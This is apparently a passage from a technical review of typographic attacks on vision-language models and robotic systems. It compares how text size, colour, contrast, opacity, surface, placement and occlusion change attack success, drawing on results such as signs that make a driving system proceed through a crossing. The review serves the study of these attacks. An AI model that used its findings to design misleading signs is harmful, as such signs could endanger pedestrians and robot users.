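A robot rarely depends on a single photograph. If each frame misleads the model with probability p and the frames are independent, the chance that at least one of n frames succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each frame independently had a 25% chance of success, Llama's rate on grass, the chance of at least one success in four frames would be 68%. The real rate would probably be lower, because neighbouring frames share the same light, distance and often the same blur. But the letters also get larger in each new frame as a vehicle drives towards a sign, which Ling and colleagues give as a reason the attack can succeed on a planned route.

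The effect of a single misclassified frame depends on how the system uses it. A robot that acts only when most frames agree would ignore an isolated error. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) studied a simulated household robot that instead stores object labels in a three-dimensional map. In several trials, CLIP mistook a sticker for the requested object once, and the robot explored elsewhere for several seconds before returning to pick up the sticker without checking again.

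The robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of 59 trials. Iranmanesh and Liu had added CLIP to the robot because its original detector isn't vulnerable to written words. The result shows how a single readable frame can be enough for the attack to succeed. They didn't vary the number of frames or the image quality, so the result doesn't show how often a blurry video would contain a readable frame.

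Comparing frames can also help a defender. Li and Chen checked whether the object carrying the text changed position, size and orientation naturally as the camera moved, and told the model to ignore the text if those changes weren't natural. This reduced attack success from 63.1% to 50.9% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 65.1% to 50.4% on GPT-4o mini. A real sign fixed to a wall would pass this check even if the camera took many sharp frames.

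## Font, colour, contrast and surface

A large, sharp word that faces the camera can still be unreadable if its luminance (brightness) is too close to that of its background. Changing the colour, font or surface usually changes this contrast too, so it is hard to tell whether that change or the contrast altered a model's answer.

### Brightness and hue

The luminance of a colour is a weighted sum of its red, green and blue light. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, gives the weights in *MathML version of the relative luminance definition*:

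L = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

R, G and B measure the amount of each kind of light from 0 to 1. Green counts for about ten times as much as blue. The W3C contrast ratio, which *working with color* explains with examples, compares the lighter colour with the darker one:

ratio = (L_lighter + 0.05) / (L_darker + 0.05)

The ratio is 1:1 for two equally bright colours and 21:1 for black and white.

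Pure red letters on a medium grey background (all pixel values 127 out of 255) have a contrast ratio of 1:1, because both colours have a luminance of about 0.21. The colours are easy to tell apart, but the word would disappear completely in a black-and-white copy of the image. On white, the same red has a contrast ratio of 4:1.

W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.6:Contrast (Enhanced) (Level AAA)* cites a 1991 study for the claim that hue has minimal or no effect on how well people with normal colour vision read. A vision-language model receives separate red, green and blue values, so it might read a red word on a grey background better than a person can. But JPEG files often store hue at a lower resolution than brightness, which would blur the edges of small red letters before the model receives them.

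### Faint and coloured text

Cheng and colleagues also varied opacity and colour in their 2024 tests of LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP. Opacity sets how much of the background shows through a letter. If α is the opacity, each pixel becomes

pixel = α × text colour + (1 − α) × background colour

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost compared with clean images.

| Model and task | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
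|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5, objects | 0.2 | 11.0 | 47.0 | 57.6 | 58.2 |
| LLaVA 1.5, colours | 20.0 | 25.3 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 30.0 |
| LLaVA 1.5, counting | 8.1 | 17.6 | 26.8 | 34.7 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA 1.5, reasoning | 9.4 | 24.1 | 31.4 | 36.4 | 39.8 |
| InstructBLIP, objects | 3.0 | 9.7 | 17.0 | 28.0 | 36.2 |
| InstructBLIP, colours | 10.5 | 15.8 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 30.5 |
| InstructBLIP, counting | 7.9 | 12.3 | 17.4 | 25.5 | 32.1 |
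| InstructBLIP, reasoning | 2.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 25.6 | 31.2 |

Fainter text does less damage on every task, but the size of the effect varies a lot. On the object task, text at 20% opacity has almost no effect on LLaVA, but the model loses another 36 points as opacity rises from 40% to 60%. On the colour task, it loses 20 points with even the faintest text and only 10 more when the text is fully opaque. The two tasks use different images, so the same opacity may produce different contrasts.

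According to the paper's text, 20% opacity lowers accuracy on the object task by 16.6%, but its detailed results show losses of 0.2 and 3.0 points. The 16.6 is LLaVA's loss from 3-pixel text, and the 11% reported for 6-pixel text is LLaVA's loss at 40% opacity, so both numbers seem to have been reported under the wrong settings.

Cheng and colleagues tested 23 colours: seven hues in three shades each, plus black and white. The following colours caused the smallest and largest losses, in percentage points.

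| Task | LLaVA, smallest | LLaVA, largest | InstructBLIP, smallest | InstructBLIP, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 39.0 (dark orange) | 60.0 (yellow) | 11.8 (dark yellow) | 33.4 (white) |
| Colours | 24.2 (black) | 31.5 (light yellow) | 15.3 (green) | 32.4 (light yellow) |
| Counting | 33.4 (light orange) | 50.2 (black) | 24.5 (light green) | 47.1 (black) |
| Reasoning | 23.9 (dark orange) | 39.9 (yellow) | 7.9 (dark yellow) | 29.1 (white) |

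Every colour reduced accuracy on every task, but the choice of colour could change the loss by more than 20 points. On the object task, very light colours such as white and yellow tended to lower accuracy the most, and black also had a fairly strong effect. Middling shades such as dark orange and dark yellow had the least effect. This is consistent with contrast mattering more than hue, because middling shades are more likely to match some part of an ordinary photograph.

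Black is the most damaging colour for both models on the counting task, perhaps because more of those images have pale backgrounds. Blue and cyan lower LLaVA's score on the object task by almost the same amount, 54.8 and 54.6 points, which also suggests that hue matters little. If the names refer to the standard screen colours, cyan has about eleven times the luminance of blue, but both can contrast well with a photograph, cyan against dark areas and blue against light ones.

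These results don't separate hue from contrast, because the same colour has a different contrast in each picture. Anyone with the images could calculate the contrast ratio between each word and its background, then check whether hue still predicts the loss after accounting for contrast. Cheng and colleagues also suggest that text could mislead models while blending into the background. The colour test doesn't show this, because they didn't match the colours to the backgrounds, and the faintest text did almost no harm on the object task.

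### Where contrast stops mattering

Balakrishnan and colleagues found that contrast had almost no effect on newer models. They started from black 20-pixel text on a white page and halved the contrast, inverted the colours or made the background grey. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
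| Half contrast | 7.6% | 14.9% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Inverted colours | 5.4% | 17.4% | 74.0% | 43.5% |
| Grey background | 8.1% | 17.0% | 76.0% | 44.0% |

The largest change is 3.1 points, for Claude at half contrast, but repeating a test in this study could move a rate by nearly 5 points. Chance is a better explanation for the attack's slight gains on GPT-4o and Qwen with the grey background. The paper suggests that the grey increased the contrast, but black text has less contrast on grey than on white.

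The two studies probably don't conflict, because they tested very different contrasts. Halving the difference between black and white pixel values lowers the contrast ratio from 21:1 to between 4:1 and 6:1, depending on how the software does it, which is still comfortable to read. White text at 20% opacity on medium grey has a ratio of only 1.4:1. Cheng and colleagues also drew their text over photographs, where edges and textures interfere with the letters, while Balakrishnan and colleagues used a plain page.

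Size matters too. Suppose random noise is the only thing that makes a letter hard to read. If the letter covers N pixels, its signal grows with contrast times N, while the noise grows with √N. The letter therefore stands out in proportion to contrast times √N. Since N grows with the square of the letter's height, this is the same as

visibility ∝ contrast × height

By this rule, 20-pixel text at half contrast should be about as readable as 10-pixel text at full contrast. Attacks with 10-pixel text already succeed about as often as those with larger text, which would explain why halving the contrast made little difference.

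The older results allow a rough check. Fading 15-pixel text to 60% opacity should have about the same effect as shrinking it to 9 pixels. LLaVA lost 47.0 points with the faded text and 50.2 with the smaller text on objects, 26.8 and 25.2 on counting, and 31.4 and 31.6 on reasoning. The losses differ more on the colour task, at 29.5 and 22.0. The prediction fails for 40% opacity and 6-pixel text, where LLaVA lost 17.6 and 2.0 points on counting, because very small letters have too few pixels to keep their shape and large faint ones still have plenty.

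InstructBLIP fits the rule less well, so the rule is only a rough guide. It still supports the idea that contrast matters mainly when a model can barely read the text, as does the drop in Mistral's rate when low contrast was combined with blur and noise. Repeating the half-contrast test at 8 or 10 pixels would test this idea more directly. If the idea is right, attack success should fall sharply at those sizes.

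### Do coloured signs work better?

Burbano and colleagues claim that colour can decide whether a sign misleads a robot. In one example, a person holds up a sign in front of a driving system based on GPT-4o while pedestrians cross the road. The system correctly stops, but it drives on when the same word appears in different colours. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, describes the sign that failed as black on neon green and the one that worked as yellow on a darker green.

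Higher contrast probably can't explain the difference. With typical values for these colours, the failed sign has a contrast ratio of about 15:1 and the successful one about 5:1. The exact shades may differ, but yellow lettering would need an almost black background to reach 15:1. The second sign may have looked more official to the model because white or yellow lettering on green is common on road signs in some countries, though this is a guess.

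The different results for the two coloured signs could also be due to chance. GPT-4o can give different answers to the same image, so the researchers ran the driving system eleven times on each unaltered street image to find its usual response. They don't say how many times they ran it on each coloured sign. Two signs that each work half the time could produce one failure and one success.

The broader evidence comes from a comparison between black-and-white signs and signs in colours chosen by the attack software.

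| Task | GPT-4o, black and white | GPT-4o, chosen colours | InternVL, black and white | InternVL, chosen colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 25.5% | 72.8% | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Finding a police car | 86.5% | 92.0% | 84.9% | 92.5% |
| Driving on | 66.2% | 84.2% | 50.6% | 55.2% |

All six rates are 5 to 47 points higher with the chosen colours. Burbano and colleagues conclude that better visual features make the attack stronger. However, the black-and-white test used every phrase on the software's shortlist, while the coloured test used only the phrase that the software selected together with the colours. The gain therefore combines the effects of colour and wording.

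Differences in wording alone could produce even the largest gap. The software chose from ten phrases. If one worked 72.8% of the time in black and white and the other nine worked 20% of the time, the average would be about 25%, almost exactly the black-and-white result for GPT-4o on drone landing. To isolate colour, the researchers would need to show the selected phrase in both colour schemes on the same images.

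They did test the reverse case, pairing good colours with wording that the software had not optimised. Against GPT-4o, these attacks worked 6.3% of the time on drone landing and never on finding the police car, so colour couldn't make up for weak wording in those tests.

The paper's introduction lists colour, font, size and placement among the features that the attack optimises. In the main experiments, the software varied only the wording and colours. Ismail nevertheless reports that fonts affected the outcome, and The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* says the software adjusted font size and placement. A variant tested separately on InternVL could change size, position and rotation, and it performed about the same as the main method. None of these experiments compared fonts.

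An appendix tests rain simulated with a software filter, which had no consistent effect on attack success. Against GPT-4o, success stayed at about 72% on drone landing and fell from 91% to 80% on finding the police car. Against InternVL, it rose by about 10 percentage points on both tasks. The filter covers the whole image, so it may also have made the real buildings and cars harder to recognise.

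Printing also makes any colour result less certain. Ordinary printer inks can't reproduce a neon green from a screen, and the light in the scene changes how the ink looks to the camera. Blue ink reflects little of the light from a warm yellow lamp, so it appears darker than in daylight. Black text on white paper changes much less. The printed signs in the robot test worked, but the researchers didn't print the same words in other colours.

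### Bags, books, screens and posters

Ling and colleagues put their text on four surfaces in front of their ground vehicle and measured these attack success rates.

| Model | Paper bag | Book | Screen | Wall poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 85% | 98% | 86% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 92% | 98% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 60% | 98% | 43% |
| Gemini 1 Pro (002) | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
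| Gemini 1 Flash | 98% | 98% | 98% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 60% | 50% | 5% | 40% |

Success rates differed considerably between surfaces, although, as the paper notes, they were very low in only a few cases, such as Llama with the screen. On average, the attack worked 92% of the time with the bag and 69% with the poster. The rate against Claude fell from 98% with the bag to 43% with the poster, and the rate against Gemini 1 Flash fell from 98% to 62%.

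Volunteers rated the text 5 out of 5 for readability on all four surfaces, so poor legibility to people can't explain these gaps. But the paper doesn't report the size of the letters on each surface, how glossy the surfaces were, or exactly where they were placed. A book cover usually has less room for text than a poster, and a poster has to hang on a wall, which may put it farther from the camera or nearer the edge of the picture than a bag on the floor. The results therefore compare particular objects in particular positions and can't isolate the effect of the material.

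The screen result for Llama is especially strange. The other five models followed the text on the screen 98% of the time, so it must have been readable in the photographs. Llama might have been more sensitive to reflections or to the fine stripes that can appear when a camera photographs a display. Or it might have read the text but treated it as something shown on a screen instead of an instruction. The reported figure could also be a misprint. Asking Llama to copy out the text would have shown whether it could read it.

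Bright light reduces a screen's contrast, while matt paper keeps nearly the same contrast indoors and outdoors. Suppose a display's white areas emit 300 candelas per square metre (a measure of brightness), its black areas emit 0.3, and its glass scatters 5% of the light that falls on it. In an office at 500 lux, the scattered light adds about 8 candelas per square metre to both, leaving white 37 times as bright as black. Outdoors at 10,000 lux, it adds about 160, and white is only about three times as bright. An attack that works as well on a screen as on a paper bag indoors might therefore work less well on the screen outdoors, though the screen would have the advantage in the dark.

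### Typefaces, pens and capitals

No published attack study seems to vary only the typeface. Cheng and colleagues didn't vary it, and Balakrishnan and colleagues used one sans-serif font throughout. SCAM compares handwriting with Roboto, but only the handwriting was photographed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of typeface.

Stroke weight should matter when letters are small, because a line narrower than a pixel mixes with the paper around it. Suppose someone writes letters 15 mm tall with a pen that leaves a 0.6 mm line. If the letters are 10 pixels tall in the final image, the line is only 0.4 pixels wide. With ink that reflects 5% of the light and paper that reflects 80%, the pixel containing the line has an average brightness of

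0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 80% = 50%

On the measure C used earlier, contrast drops from 0.88 to 0.23. Resizing could weaken the handwriting in SCAM in this way. A marker with a 3 mm line would leave strokes 2 pixels wide and keep nearly all of the contrast, although very thick strokes can fill the gaps inside letters such as "e" and "a". A test would have to record pen width, which SCAM's published comparison doesn't separate out.

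The effect of letter case is also easy to confuse with that of size. Capitals are taller than most lowercase letters, so a word in capitals should stay readable at a greater distance than a lowercase word in the same font size. Lowercase words have more varied outlines, which might help a model guess them when they are blurred. A fair comparison would match letter height instead of font size, and no attack study seems to have done this.

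People and models may read different things in decorative lettering. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) studies lettering with two layers of text and reports that vision-language models read only one, although both are legible. A volunteer's readability score may therefore be a poor guide to which words a model reads on a sign.

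## Placement relative to the object, and occlusion

Suppose someone photographs a mug with a misleading note stuck on it, then moves the note to the edge of the table and takes another picture. The word is now in a different part of the frame, farther from the mug, and no longer covering any of it. If the model makes fewer mistakes on the second picture, any of these changes could be the reason.

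Most placement tests don't separate the text's position in the image from its distance to the object or from occlusion. People usually centre the object in a photograph, so text in the middle tends to be close to the object and often covers part of it.

### Sixteen places in the frame

Cheng and colleagues tested digital text by dividing each image into a four-by-four grid and writing the wrong answer in one cell at a time. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy LLaVA 1.5 lost on the object and colour tasks with the word in each column, from left to right.

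| Row | Objects, 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Colours, 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 35.6 | 48.6 | 53.0 | 34.6 | 8.0 | 14.1 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Upper middle | 41.0 | 50.6 | 56.2 | 37.6 | 8.0 | 17.7 | 17.7 | 6.9 |
| Lower middle | 43.8 | 54.8 | 58.6 | 39.8 | 9.5 | 26.4 | 28.5 | 7.5 |
| Bottom | 38.8 | 51.2 | 53.0 | 34.4 | 8.0 | 29.5 | 32.6 | 5.4 |

The gap between the least and most damaging cells is 24 points on objects, 28 on colours, 15 on commonsense questions and about 9 on counting. InstructBLIP is less sensitive to position, with gaps of 7 to 12 points on the four tasks.

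The paper concludes that text has a significant effect wherever it is placed. This holds for objects, where LLaVA loses 34 points even with the text in the least effective position. On colours, however, LLaVA loses only 5 points when the word is in the top right corner, and some of that loss could be chance because there were fewer than 200 images.

Cheng and colleagues then fixed the position for their main dataset, saying they had picked the settings with the strongest effect. They chose the second cell of the second row, which isn't the most damaging cell for either model on any task, so their main reported losses don't come from a worst-case position. For InstructBLIP on the commonsense questions, that cell is the least damaging of the sixteen.

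On the object task, moving the word sideways affects LLaVA much more than moving it up or down. Text in the two outer columns lowers the score by about 15 points less on average than text in the two inner ones, while the rows differ by 6 points at most. This difference between rows and columns suggests that distance from the centre is not the only factor.

Cropping might explain the difference. CLIP's standard software shrinks a picture until its short side fits the model's input, then keeps only the central square. On a 4:3 picture, this removes an eighth of the width from each side, or half of each outer column, so a word centered in that column would lose about half its letters. InstructBLIP's usual software squeezes the whole picture into a square without cropping. Text in the outer columns lowers InstructBLIP's score on objects by only about 3 points less than text in the inner columns,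 as expected if cropping is the cause.

However, LLaVA 1.5 normally pads images to a square instead of cropping them, so the explanation works only if the images were cropped in the test. Repeating the test with padded images would settle this.

The other possible explanation is that text does more damage when it is closer to a relevant object. A photograph of a single animal usually has the animal in the middle, while a picture for a counting question may have objects all over it, so no cell is far from one. On the counting task, text in the outer columns is nearly as damaging to LLaVA as text in the inner columns. But the counting images also come from a different source and may have different shapes, so these results fit either explanation.

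### Close to what the question asks about

Cao and colleagues mapped the effect of placement much more finely, though on only two images. They wrote a wrong answer at points 10 pixels apart across each picture and asked the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.5 a question with two options. At each point p they recorded

S(p) = z_wrong − z_right

where z is the model's raw score for an answer, called a logit. If only the two answers are possible, the model gives the wrong one a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−S)), which is 50% when S is 0 and 88% when S is 2.

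In the first picture, the question was about the colour of a white towel, and the added word "gray" had its strongest effect around the towel. In the second, the model had to identify a garter snake, and the added word "plate" had its strongest effect around the snake's body. This suggests that the most sensitive place depends on the question as well as the picture.

The maps show differences only as colours, and the paper's text gives no figures for them, so it is hard to know how often moving the word would change the answer. A rise in S from −8 to −4 would look large on such a map, yet the model would still choose the right answer 98% of the time. Both maps also mix the effect of placing the word near the snake with the effect of hiding part of the snake, since a word written on the snake does both.

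A later test in the same paper used many more questions and moved the text from the centre of the image to a region that GPT-4o had judged relevant to the question, keeping the wording and lettering the same. This raised the attack success rate on LLaVA. Adjusting the positions to look more natural lowered the rate slightly, but it stayed above the rate for centred text. Some of the chosen regions were on the object itself, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of closeness to the object either.

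Cao and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for often covering important features and so succeeding by obstruction. One of the older attacks they tested helps check this, because it puts the word on a white margin beside the picture, where it can't cover anything. These are the attack success rates on the two-option questions, in per cent.

| Model and task | No text | Centre | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
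| LLaVA 1.5, objects | 1.2 | 43.8 | 18.0 |
| LLaVA 1.5, colours | 10.8 | 19.5 | 11.3 |
| LLaVA 1.5, counting | 16.3 | 46.1 | 52.1 |
| LLaVA 1.5, reasoning | 9.7 | 42.9 | 31.0 |
| InstructBLIP, objects | 2.6 | 29.6 | 32.6 |
| InstructBLIP, colours | 8.7 | 29.2 | 27.7 |
| InstructBLIP, counting | 26.3 | 44.7 | 62.6 |
| InstructBLIP, reasoning | 14.7 | 39.0 | 44.9 |
| GPT-4o, objects | 0.2 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
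| GPT-4o, colours | 3.1 | 10.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o, counting | 2.4 | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning | 6.6 | 26.0 | 17.7 |

Typographic attacks can work without hiding any part of the object. On the counting task, a number in the margin raises LLaVA's rate from 16% to 52% and InstructBLIP's from 26% to 63%, and it works better on both models than a number in the centre.

Placement still matters for some models. Text in the centre misleads GPT-4o more effectively than text in the margin on all four tasks, and LLaVA on three, but InstructBLIP is more often misled by text in the margin. Margin text has almost no effect on LLaVA in the colour task. LLaVA can evidently read text there, since it follows it on the counting task, so the text's distance from the object may protect the model on the colour task.

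The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because a white margin also gives the letters a plain background and can shrink the picture when software resizes the image to fit the model. The table omits the fourth model the paper tested, MiniGPT-v2, because its published rates for colours and counting are identical under all conditions, which looks like a copying mistake.

In the closest physical test, a robot experiment, Burbano and colleagues found no clear difference for either model between a sign on the obstacle and one beside it.

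### Attention maps and a sign in three places

Ling and colleagues tried to predict from the scene alone which locations would work, without testing text in each one. They used an attention map, which shows how strongly a vision encoder draws on each part of an image at a particular stage of processing.

CLIP's patch-based encoders include an extra element called the class token, which collects information from the patches and becomes the summary of the whole image. At each layer, the encoder computes a number that reflects how well patch s matches what the class token is looking for, and turns these numbers into weights:

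a(s) = exp(q · k(s) / √d) / Σ exp(q · k(j) / √d)

Here q is a list of numbers from the class token, k(s) is a list of the same length d from patch s, and the sum covers everything the token can attend to. The weights add up to 1. In an image with 576 patches, an even spread would give each patch about 0.17%, so a patch with 2% contributes far more than average.

Each layer of the encoder does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. Ling and colleagues averaged the last layer's weights over the heads, then averaged the resulting maps over a sequence of video frames. High values marked the regions that CLIP's summary drew on heavily throughout the sequence.

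The paper checks the attention map by dividing a scene into blocks, placing the text in each block in turn and measuring the attack success rate. Success rates tended to be higher in the regions the map highlighted than in the areas around them. The paper calls this a strong correlation, but its text doesn't give a correlation coefficient, and without one it is hard to judge how closely two coloured maps match.

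They also placed the same sign in three real locations. The attack succeeded 70% of the time in the location with the lowest attention, 82% in the middle one and 87% in the one with the highest. The paper doesn't state which model produced these rates or how many trials there were. With 100 trials in each location, the difference between 70% and 87% would probably be real, but the one between 82% and 87% could easily be due to chance. With 30 trials in each, even the larger difference would be uncertain. If attention had no effect, the three success rates would still fall in the predicted order one time in six.

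Moving a real sign changes its attention value, but it can also change the distance to the camera, the viewing angle, the light and the background. In the same study's distance test, moving the sign from 2 to 3 metres away lowered the average success rate by 13 points, so a modest difference in distance could produce most of the gap between the best and worst locations.

Attention and attack success could also rise together without attention causing the success. A region may get a lot of attention because it contains a prominent object near the middle of the frame, and text there may work well because it is close to that object, large or easy to read.

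The attention map also comes from CLIP, which stands in for the models under attack. Ling and colleagues couldn't inspect GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, whose vision encoders may be quite different. Even for CLIP, the last layer's attention weights miss a lot, because earlier layers have already moved information between patches. A patch that gets little attention may have passed its content to another.

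Averaging attention over the heads may hide the most relevant ones. Iranmanesh and Liu describe earlier research that traced CLIP's sensitivity to written words to specialised heads in the later layers, which carry information about the text to the class token. This is better evidence that attention plays a part in typographic attacks on CLIP, but it concerns particular heads processing text already in the image, so it doesn't show that average attention in a scene without text predicts where a word would have the most influence.

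The map also leaves out the question. Cheng and colleagues used a different method, Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that most affect a chosen score. They applied it to CLIP with their picture of a cat labelled "dog". For the same image, the highlighted area was mainly the cat's face when the caption mentioned a cat, and mainly the written word when it mentioned a dog. A map that doesn't take the question into account can't capture this shift, or the dependence on the question in Cao and colleagues' two examples.

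A stronger test would compare locations with high and low attention at the same distance, angle and brightness, and record how often the model gave the target answer when the sign was blank. It would also need many locations, because three are too few to separate the effect of attention from the effects of other differences between them.

### When the label hides the object

A label can cause a mistake without anyone reading it. If a note covers most of a clock face, the model might fail to recognise the clock whatever the note says. The total loss has two parts:

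total loss = (accuracy without a note − accuracy with a blank note) + (accuracy with a blank note − accuracy with a written note)

A study that only compares pictures with and without a label measures the effect of hiding the object plus the effect of the word.

The blanked notes in SCAM isolate the effect of occlusion, because the word is removed but the note stays. For the main selection of models that Westerhoff and colleagues present, accuracy with a blank note ranges from about 97% to 99.6%. Occlusion therefore can't directly lower these models' accuracy by more than about 3 points, even if they would identify every object correctly without the note.

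For OpenAI's CLIP model with the 336-pixel input, the word causes the whole 65-point drop in accuracy between blank and written notes, and the note itself can account for less than 1 point more. SCAM also found that larger notes go with lower accuracy. If this were simply because larger notes hide more of the object, accuracy would also fall with the blank notes, but their scores leave room for only a very small drop.

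SCAM doesn't show that covering an object is harmless, because its contributors put most notes beside the object and few notes cover much of it. The two-option test also makes recognition easy. A model shown half a clock only has to choose between "clock" and "taxi", but it might answer "plate" to an open question.

Covering part of an object and adding a word can together cause an error that neither would cause alone, and the subtraction misses this. Suppose, using invented scores, that a contrastive model gives a picture 0.28 for "clock" and 0.18 for "taxi". A blank note over part of the clock lowers the clock's score to 0.25, and the model is still right. Writing "taxi" on the note raises the taxi's score to 0.26, and now the model is wrong. With the whole clock visible, the word would have failed. The blank-note test would attribute this error entirely to the word, although the covering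 was also necessary. The effect could occur in any model that weighs visual evidence against written evidence.

According to Westerhoff and colleagues, SCAM is the first to provide matched clean versions of the same scenes, a control missing from the older photographed sets (PAINT, RTA-100 and the 2022 set by Materzyńska and colleagues). When a model gets half the objects in RTA-100 wrong, the score alone doesn't show how many it would have missed with a blank label in the same place.

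Digital tests usually have no such control either, but they often need it less. An eight-letter word in 15-pixel type covers about 60 by 15 pixels, or about 0.5% of a 500-by-375-pixel image. This is too little to hide a dog that fills the frame, but it could hide a small object the model has to count or part of a towel whose colour it has to name. A string of meaningless letters in the same place would be a simple control for both problems.

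### When something hides the text

Branches, people and door frames can also cover part of a misleading sign. Direct tests are hard to find, and none of the attack studies discussed so far seems to have deliberately covered part of the wording. The claims below about partly covered attack text are therefore inferred from geometry and research on reading.

A narrow object close to the camera hides a surprisingly wide strip of a distant sign. If an object of width w stands at distance d and the sign is at distance D, the hidden strip is about

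w × D / d

wide. A pole 3 cm across and 1 metre away hides 9 cm of a sign at 3 metres, nearly a third of a 30 cm sheet. When the camera moves sideways by x, the strip moves across the sign by

x × (D − d) / d

In this example, a 10 cm sidestep moves it 20 cm. A moving camera may therefore capture every letter at some point, even if no single frame shows the whole word. Whether this helps the attack depends on whether the system combines text from several frames or processes each frame separately.

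Current models seem to be worse than people at reading incomplete letters. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) tested models on text in different writing systems that had been cut up or overlapped but that people could still read. Models with near-perfect scores on clean text did much worse on this text. If the same holds for signs behind branches, covering part of an attack should often weaken it, and checking whether people can still read the words would overestimate the danger. But cutting through a letter is different from blocking it with an object, and the paper tested whether models could read the text, not whether the text misled them.

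*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) compared 18 systems on 812 images, including documents, signs, handwriting and charts, and found that systems with higher accuracy on clean images weren't necessarily more robust to visual damage. A newer model that reads clean signs better than an older one might therefore read damaged ones no better.

A model may also fill in hidden text. In an example of partly obscured text from *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Optical Character Recognition in Dynamic Video Environments* (2025), Claude read "BASE" as "Baseline" and added the word "progress". RapidOCR, a conventional text reader, read the same image as "BAEness". Claude's output looks more like language, but it is also wrong. Single examples like these don't show how often this happens.

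*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud et al., 2026) provides more systematic evidence by comparing five open vision-language models with two traditional text readers on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When the researchers altered individual characters, every vision-language model's output differed more from the displayed text than either traditional system's did. The models seem to rely partly on which words are likely, though the paper also found that similar-looking errors could depend on the image to very different degrees.

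A model's guesses about hidden letters could help or hurt an attack. If a leaf hides one letter of "taxi", the model may still recover the word, especially when the question offers "taxi" as an option. If the visible letters fit several words, the model may choose a different one and give neither the right answer nor the attacker's. An instruction has more words, which give the model more context for guessing, but occlusion can also hide the one word that determines the instruction's meaning.

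If models read only one of two overlapping layers of text, as in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, writing across a misleading word might replace it for the model rather than make it harder to read. The added text could stop the attack entirely or have no effect, depending on which layer the model reads.

Text at the edge of the frame has the same problem, because the camera cuts off some letters. Software can then remove more letters by cropping the photograph to its central square, or split a word by dividing the photograph into tiles. Some systems also send an overview image with the tiles, which may still show the whole word, but in less detail.

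Covering part of a word might affect an attack the way shrinking the text did in tests by Balakrishnan and colleagues, where success changed little until the model could no longer identify the word, then dropped sharply. But covering letters and shrinking them degrade a word differently, so the font-size results can't predict how much of a word must be covered before attack success drops.

Researchers could use SCAM's photographs to measure the effect of occlusion directly, by covering a quarter, a half or three-quarters of each handwritten word in software and asking the model to name the object and copy out the text. Covering the beginning and the end of the word in separate tests would show whether some letters matter more than others. An open question would be better than a choice between two options, because seeing the attack word in the question helps the model complete the partly covered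 word. Each version would also need a blank note with the same patch over it, in case the patch itself affects the answer.

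## Whether legibility explains the results

Distance, blur, rotation and faint ink all make text harder to read, so a single explanation might cover them all. Under the legibility hypothesis, each condition matters only through how well the model can read the text. To test it, it helps to split success into two factors:

success = P(read) × P(swayed if read)

An attack's success rate is the chance that the model reads the text multiplied by the chance that the text, once read, changes the answer in the way the attacker wants. Suppose a model reads a sharp sign 90% of the time and gives the attacker's intended answer for half the signs it reads. The attack succeeds 45% of the time (0.9 × 0.5). If blur cuts the reading rate to 30% and changes nothing else, the success rate falls to 15% (0.3 × 0.5).

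If the hypothesis is right, capture conditions change only the first factor. A success rate alone can't show this, because 0.15 could also be 0.5 × 0.3, which would mean that the model still reads half of the blurred signs but is misled less often by the ones it reads. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires a separate measurement of how often the model reads the sign.

The formula also omits cases where the model gives the attacker's answer without reading the sign. If this happens 10% of the time when the sign goes unread, the blurred sign's score is 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22.

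### The distance between a picture and its text

Balakrishnan and colleagues looked for an explanation in embedding distance. They turned each image of a request, I, and the same request as typed text, p, into two lists of numbers, scaled both lists to length 1, and measured the gap between them:

d = ‖ ImageEnc(I) / ‖ImageEnc(I)‖ − TextEnc(p) / ‖TextEnc(p)‖ ‖

This distance is another form of the cosine similarity used by contrastive models, since d² = 2 − 2 cos. It is 0 when the lists point the same way and about 1.41 when they are at right angles. The idea is that if the picture is close to the typed request, the model is in effect reading the text in the picture. With JinaCLIP, the average distance fell from 1.265 for 6-pixel text to 1.090 for 28-pixel text, so the cosine similarity rose from 0.20 to 0.41.

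They calculated the distances with two embedding models, JinaCLIP and Qwen3-VL-Embedding. Across the twelve font sizes, the correlation between distance and attack success ranged from −0.71 to −0.93. A correlation of −1 would mean that success falls in a perfectly straight line as distance grows.

These correlations are high, but attack success is flat above about 10 to 12 pixels while the distance keeps falling. The step from 6 to 8 pixels accounts for 89% of the total rise in Mistral's success rate but only 13% of the total fall in JinaCLIP's distance. The two smallest font sizes could therefore be producing most of the correlation. The correlations below are recalculated from the published averages without those two sizes.

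| Model under attack | JinaCLIP, all sizes | JinaCLIP, 10–28 px | Qwen3-VL-Embedding, all sizes | Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 10–28 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.80 | 0.21 | −0.84 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.73 | 0.80 | −0.81 | 0.46 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.71 | −0.13 | −0.90 | −0.45 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | −0.80 | −0.57 | −0.93 | −0.59 |

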